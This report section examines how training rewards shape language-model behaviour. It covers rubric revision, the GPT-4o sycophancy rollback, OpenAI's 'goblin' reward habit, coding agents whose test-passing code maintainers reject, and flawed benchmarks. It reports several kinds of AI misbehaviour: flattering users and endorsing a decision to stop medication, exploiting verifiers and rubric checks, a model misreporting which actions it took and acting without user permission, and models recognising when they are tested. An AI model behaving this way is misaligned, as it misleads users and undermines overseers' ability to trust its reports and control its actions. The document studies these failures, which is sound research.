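Saved failures only represent mistakes the policy used to make, so a checker that does well on them may still miss new ones. In the engine task, Cieślak and Łubiński also optimized a design generator directly against the feasibility checker. The checker rated the generator's designs 99.99% likely to be feasible, but only 1.8% were, so a falling AUC can be a real warning.

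In simulations for *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the same reward record was compatible with very different trends in correctness, so the record alone can't show how correctness changed. Exact audits reduced exploitation of the verifier more when they covered a larger share of the responses that exploited it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) breaks down a verifier's errors by category, which can help a team decide where to look for errors, but it includes no training runs.

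Cieślak and Łubiński show that the parts of the loop they criticize exist separately, but they don't claim that any existing system tests and updates its checkers in exactly that way. Rubric training scores criteria one by one and adds up the scores, and some teams retrain reward models on fresh responses from the policy. They also cite results from POW3R, a rubric training method, in which 17% to 26% of criteria were already satisfied by every response and 20% to 33% by none. The loop is therefore a plausible risk for teams that combine these parts, but there is no evidence yet that it has harmed a deployed model.

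### Revising rubrics during training

A rubric criterion that every response satisfies has no effect on GRPO's comparisons, so developers may want to replace it or add new ones. In theory, revising the reward can help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee depends on such revisions, and *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error in each update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria.

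OnlineRubrics starts from rubrics written by people. At each training step, it pairs responses from the current policy with responses from either the starting model or the previous version of the policy. A language model compares eight pairs per prompt and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. After duplicates are removed, about eight new criteria are added to the original ones in the reward. The table shows win rates for a 7-billion-parameter policy on two chat tests.

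| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus comparisons with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
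| Plus comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Human-written rubrics alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length. The new criteria raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but the fixed list raised it by 2.3 points, so most of this improvement may not require revising the rubric during training.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches for sources and writes research reports. A language model reads all the responses to a prompt and the agent's search results, then writes new criteria. Some reward newly discovered knowledge, and others penalize tricks such as copying source text word for word to score well on citations. Without these evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened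 during training.

To limit computation, the method drops any evolving criterion on which all responses score the same and keeps those whose scores vary most. This rule can discard a requirement that no response meets yet, which may be the neglected one. It also favors criteria that the judge scores erratically, because random scores vary widely. The original criteria stay in the reward throughout, which limits the damage.

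Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, replace a criterion only when all eight responses to a prompt get full marks on it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and scored the results out of 100 on twelve fixed measures, averaged over four runs.

| Rubric | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| Revised by an adaptation of the *DR Tulu* method | 70.37 |
| Satisfied criteria replaced by desired qualities | 73.96 |
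| Satisfied criteria replaced by observed flaws | 75.80 |

In one case, all eight scripts contained every element the user had asked for. Under the replacement criterion, scripts earned points if the ending explained the earlier events. One script got no points because it revealed its ghost to be a fear of failure without explaining the haunting. Human raters compared 60 pairs of scripts and preferred the flaw-based version in 38 and the fixed-rubric version in 13.

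The adapted *DR Tulu* method did worse than a fixed rubric here, so revising the rubric doesn't always help, although a rival team's adaptation may not show the method at its best. Replacing a satisfied criterion also removes the penalty for violating it later. Tian and colleagues found that their policy still largely met its earlier requirements, but training lasted only two passes through the data. Other methods keep more of the old rubric. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps a fixed base rubric and retires only criteria added during training. *RuACT* (2026) keeps the satisfied criterion and adds up to three more detailed ones under it, without increasing their combined weight.

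### Finding objectives that nobody listed

OnlineRubrics often added criteria about evidence, practicality, handling uncertainty and avoiding excessive detail. Some filled real gaps in the human-written rubrics. Others were less of a discovery, because the instructions told the model to look for attempts to game the rubric and for sudden switches of language.

New criteria can also repeat the old rubric's bias toward adding content. For one chemistry question, comparisons with the starting model produced 13 new criteria. One required a concise answer, while most of the others required more material, such as purification steps, an economic analysis and advice on larger-scale production. Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure whether unmonitored qualities, such as honesty, improved. Overall preference and rubric scores improved in their tests, but those scores could rise even if one of these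 qualities fell.

Another limitation of comparing responses is that it reveals only qualities on which they differ. If every answer leaves out the danger of combining ibuprofen with blood thinners, comparing them won't reveal the omission. *Rubricon* (2026) addresses this by generating a response that satisfies the current rubric and having a separate reviewer list what is missing. Another model turns the genuine omissions into new criteria and is told to ignore steps that matter only for one way of solving the problem. This can find an omission that all the policy's responses share if the reviewer knows the subject well enough to notice it.

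Experts can supply that knowledge without writing a rubric themselves. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) derives criteria from experts' margin comments on a text. For research proposals, the process started with five criteria and added others on structure, clarity and the synthesis of earlier literature. The refined rubrics covered more of a reference rubric's criteria, and overall agreement with it improved in four of six domains. But in some domains they also included more excessive or inappropriate criteria, and training on those would reward the policy for things the experts did not want.

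## Evidence from deployed chatbots and coding agents

Companies train their commercial models on far more data than researchers used in any experiment described so far, but they publish little about their rewards. Two exceptions are reports by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on why a chatbot began to flatter its users and why later models kept mentioning goblins. For coding agents, the evidence comes mostly from people who reviewed the finished code.

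### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists users' reports, including one that the model endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

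OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including fresher data, better use of memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

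Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, which probably strengthened the effect.

A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays accurate, because the weights determine how much a gain on one signal offsets a loss on the other. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.14, but changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.02. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights. If something like this happened, the cause was perverse reward, because a franker answer would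 have earned less. That would fit the controlled experiments in which sycophancy stayed about the same when the reward model barely favored it.

OpenAI's pre-release review gave mostly good results. The model did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that user trial by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the trial partly repeated the measure that training had just begun to reward. A more flattering model would have done well in the trial even if its answers were no better.

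OpenAI's expert testers provided a more independent check, and some said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and discouraged it in the Model Spec, but no test in the release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because the user results were positive, and later called this "the wrong call".

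By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned to have volunteers test some updates before release and promised to publish each update's known limitations, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

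### What OpenAI's account can establish

OpenAI's retrospective is good evidence about the company's own decisions, especially the embarrassing ones, because OpenAI had little reason to falsely admit that it lacked a sycophancy test or that it overruled testers' doubts. The retrospective is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that the changes may have contributed. The update introduced the changes together and the rollback removed them together, so comparing the model's behavior before and after can't separate their effects.

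Georgetown Law quotes a competing explanation from Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Even if changing the system message helped, that would not show which explanation is right, because a new instruction can correct a bad one or counteract a habit from training.

OpenAI could test its explanation by repeating the training with only the thumbs reward removed and comparing how sycophantic the two models are. A Georgetown Law brief noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The brief also states as fact that the system learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them, although its main evidence is OpenAI's tentative account.

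### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides better evidence about cause. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4. They were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

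OpenAI then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher. The company had meant the reward to encourage a playful style and had not realized that it also favored these words.

Training rewarded the unwanted habit itself, rather than merely failing to penalize it, and this went unnoticed. On average, a response that mentioned a goblin scored higher than it would have without the mention.

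The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, for which it was rewarded. During training, the use of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop can strengthen such habits. The model writes rewarded responses that contain the words, some of those responses become examples for later training, and the model learns to imitate them. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused.

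OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI instructed it to avoid mentioning them in Codex, the company's coding agent.

Comparing responses to the same task shows the reward's role more clearly than the GPT-4o case does, though the responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. The evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt is less direct, because anything else in training that favored creature words would also have made them more common both with and without the prompt. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality, but it had produced two-thirds of them, so the total would have fallen anyway. GPT-5.5 is better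 evidence that the habit could persist without the personality.

OpenAI needed months to find the cause, even though software can easily count a word like "goblin". A habit such as leaving out warnings would be harder to trace because it can't be detected by counting a single word.

### Code that passes its tests

Some qualities of a program are also easier to check than others. Automated tests can run in seconds, but only an experienced reader can judge maintainability, meaning how easily other people can understand and change the code later. If tests measured everything that mattered, a project's maintainers would accept most changes that pass them.

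METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first examined this on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts, without seeing the tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its code changes and found none ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do the tasks.

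In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% acceptance as a perfect score.

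Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Averaged over five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated score. METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model has an even chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests but only 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers.

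Poor maintainability explains only part of the difference. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had also missed bugs. METR asked the maintainers not to penalize missing tests, which favored the AI. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

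Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that tests whether code meets maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would stop a maintainer from merging it. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Another limits which files the agent may change.

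In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new logging function. For warnings of several lines, it sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly to the same place. The output was correct, so an ordinary test of the program's behavior would have passed. But if someone later changed the function to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there.

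Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, raised the standard with 43% more blocking criteria and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code, the agent should also fix the same bug in a closely related part. The table gives the launch scores of four of the eight models.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
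|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of all eight models grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points, so models that look similar under a lenient standard can differ greatly under a stricter one. However, the new tasks also require larger changes, and a solution that doesn't work also gets zero, so the lower scores reflect greater difficulty as well as higher standards for quality.

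### Errors in the tests

Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked for features that the problem description did not mention. One test called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail.

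The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. In METR's study, the tests rejected valid changes for only one of the 27 issues it checked. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately looked at problems its model often failed.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. Every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, so a higher score could reflect memorization instead of skill. Neither reason concerns maintainability, so OpenAI's decision is not evidence that models sacrificed it.

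OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of tasks, human reviewers most often chose this second flaw as the main problem.

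If developers used tests with flaws like these as a training reward, overly strict tests would fail to reward correct programs, and tests that check too little would reward unfinished ones. The audits do not show whether any company has trained on such tests.

### Twice the output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that a mid-sized software company had to undo much of its AI code, although the reviews of individual changes suggest that companies relying heavily on such code might have to. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, output per developer had nearly doubled, and the company labeled about 90% of changes as written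 by AI. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging.

These results don't contradict METR's. METR judged an agent's first attempt, whereas He and colleagues counted reverts among code that developers could revise before merging it. METR's study also required good style and adherence to project standards for acceptance, while developers usually revert a change because it causes visible trouble. Code that works but is hard to understand can stay for years. Since output approached the target only in April 2026, such problems had little time to appear.

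The extra output also had a downside. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, automated tools began to review more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. He and colleagues note that the company's measure of success counted the extra output but not this shift in reviewing. This resembles the economists' problem of paying for one task when two matter, although here the pressure was on people, not on a model in training.

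*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found some signs of less human review in open-source AI projects run by 224 organizations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this difference. The review rate was much lower for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, and fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. With fewer human reviews, maintainers have fewer chances to notice poor code before merging it.

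### Evaluation gaps and training effects

The studies of coding agents show that passing tests is a poor guide to whether maintainers would accept the code, but they do not show that training on tests made the code less maintainable. METR's 2025 report suggests that training on automatically checkable rewards may help explain why agents do better on tasks that software can score. However, only a decline in maintainability would count as neglect, and the same gap would appear if maintainability had never been good or had improved more slowly than correctness.

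Comparisons between models give some evidence against a steady decline. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence because it depends on which models the comparison includes. The models also differed in size, data and training methods, so even a clear trend would not show how much of it was due to the reward.

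A better experiment would train one copy of a model on test results alone and another on test results plus maintainers' judgments. Maintainers could then review code from both copies and the original model without knowing which had written it. If the first copy wrote less maintainable code than the original, training on tests would have caused the decline. The second copy would show whether rewarding maintainability prevents it.

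### Release decisions

OpenAI's promise to let bad behavior block a release matters most when a model is otherwise better than the one it would replace. A later delay did not test that promise, because it concerned what a model could do rather than how it tended to behave, which had been the problem with GPT-4o. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expanded safety testing of its upcoming model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities.

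OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it used the pause to strengthen its training safeguards and its alignment thresholds, the standards for whether a model behaves as people intend. When it released GPT-6 Astra, it published the results of new behavior tests. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

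On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. A Wall Street Journal report by Zeff (2026), *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it also went ahead without the user's permission more often, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

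Rewarding finished tasks could produce this combination. Asking for permission interrupts a task, so a model might ask less often if asking earned no reward. Falsely reporting success could earn reward if the grader accepted the report. However, comparing two versions can't confirm either explanation unless we know what changed in training.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did poorly on behavior tests, even though it was more capable. In April 2025 the company had done the reverse, releasing the GPT-4o update on the strength of good user trials despite testers' unease. The stakes were also different, since an agent that acts without permission can do damage that a flattering chatbot can't. The 2026 decision also followed a summer of reports about misbehaving agents.

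Unlike a training reward, a release test gives the model no direct incentive to exploit it, because the model does not learn from the result. This advantage shrinks if developers keep training new versions until one passes. Suppose a test wrongly passes 10% of unsafe models. If developers try ten unsafe versions whose results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. The error rate may also be higher for models that recognize when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra often does, according to the AI newsletter Transformer.
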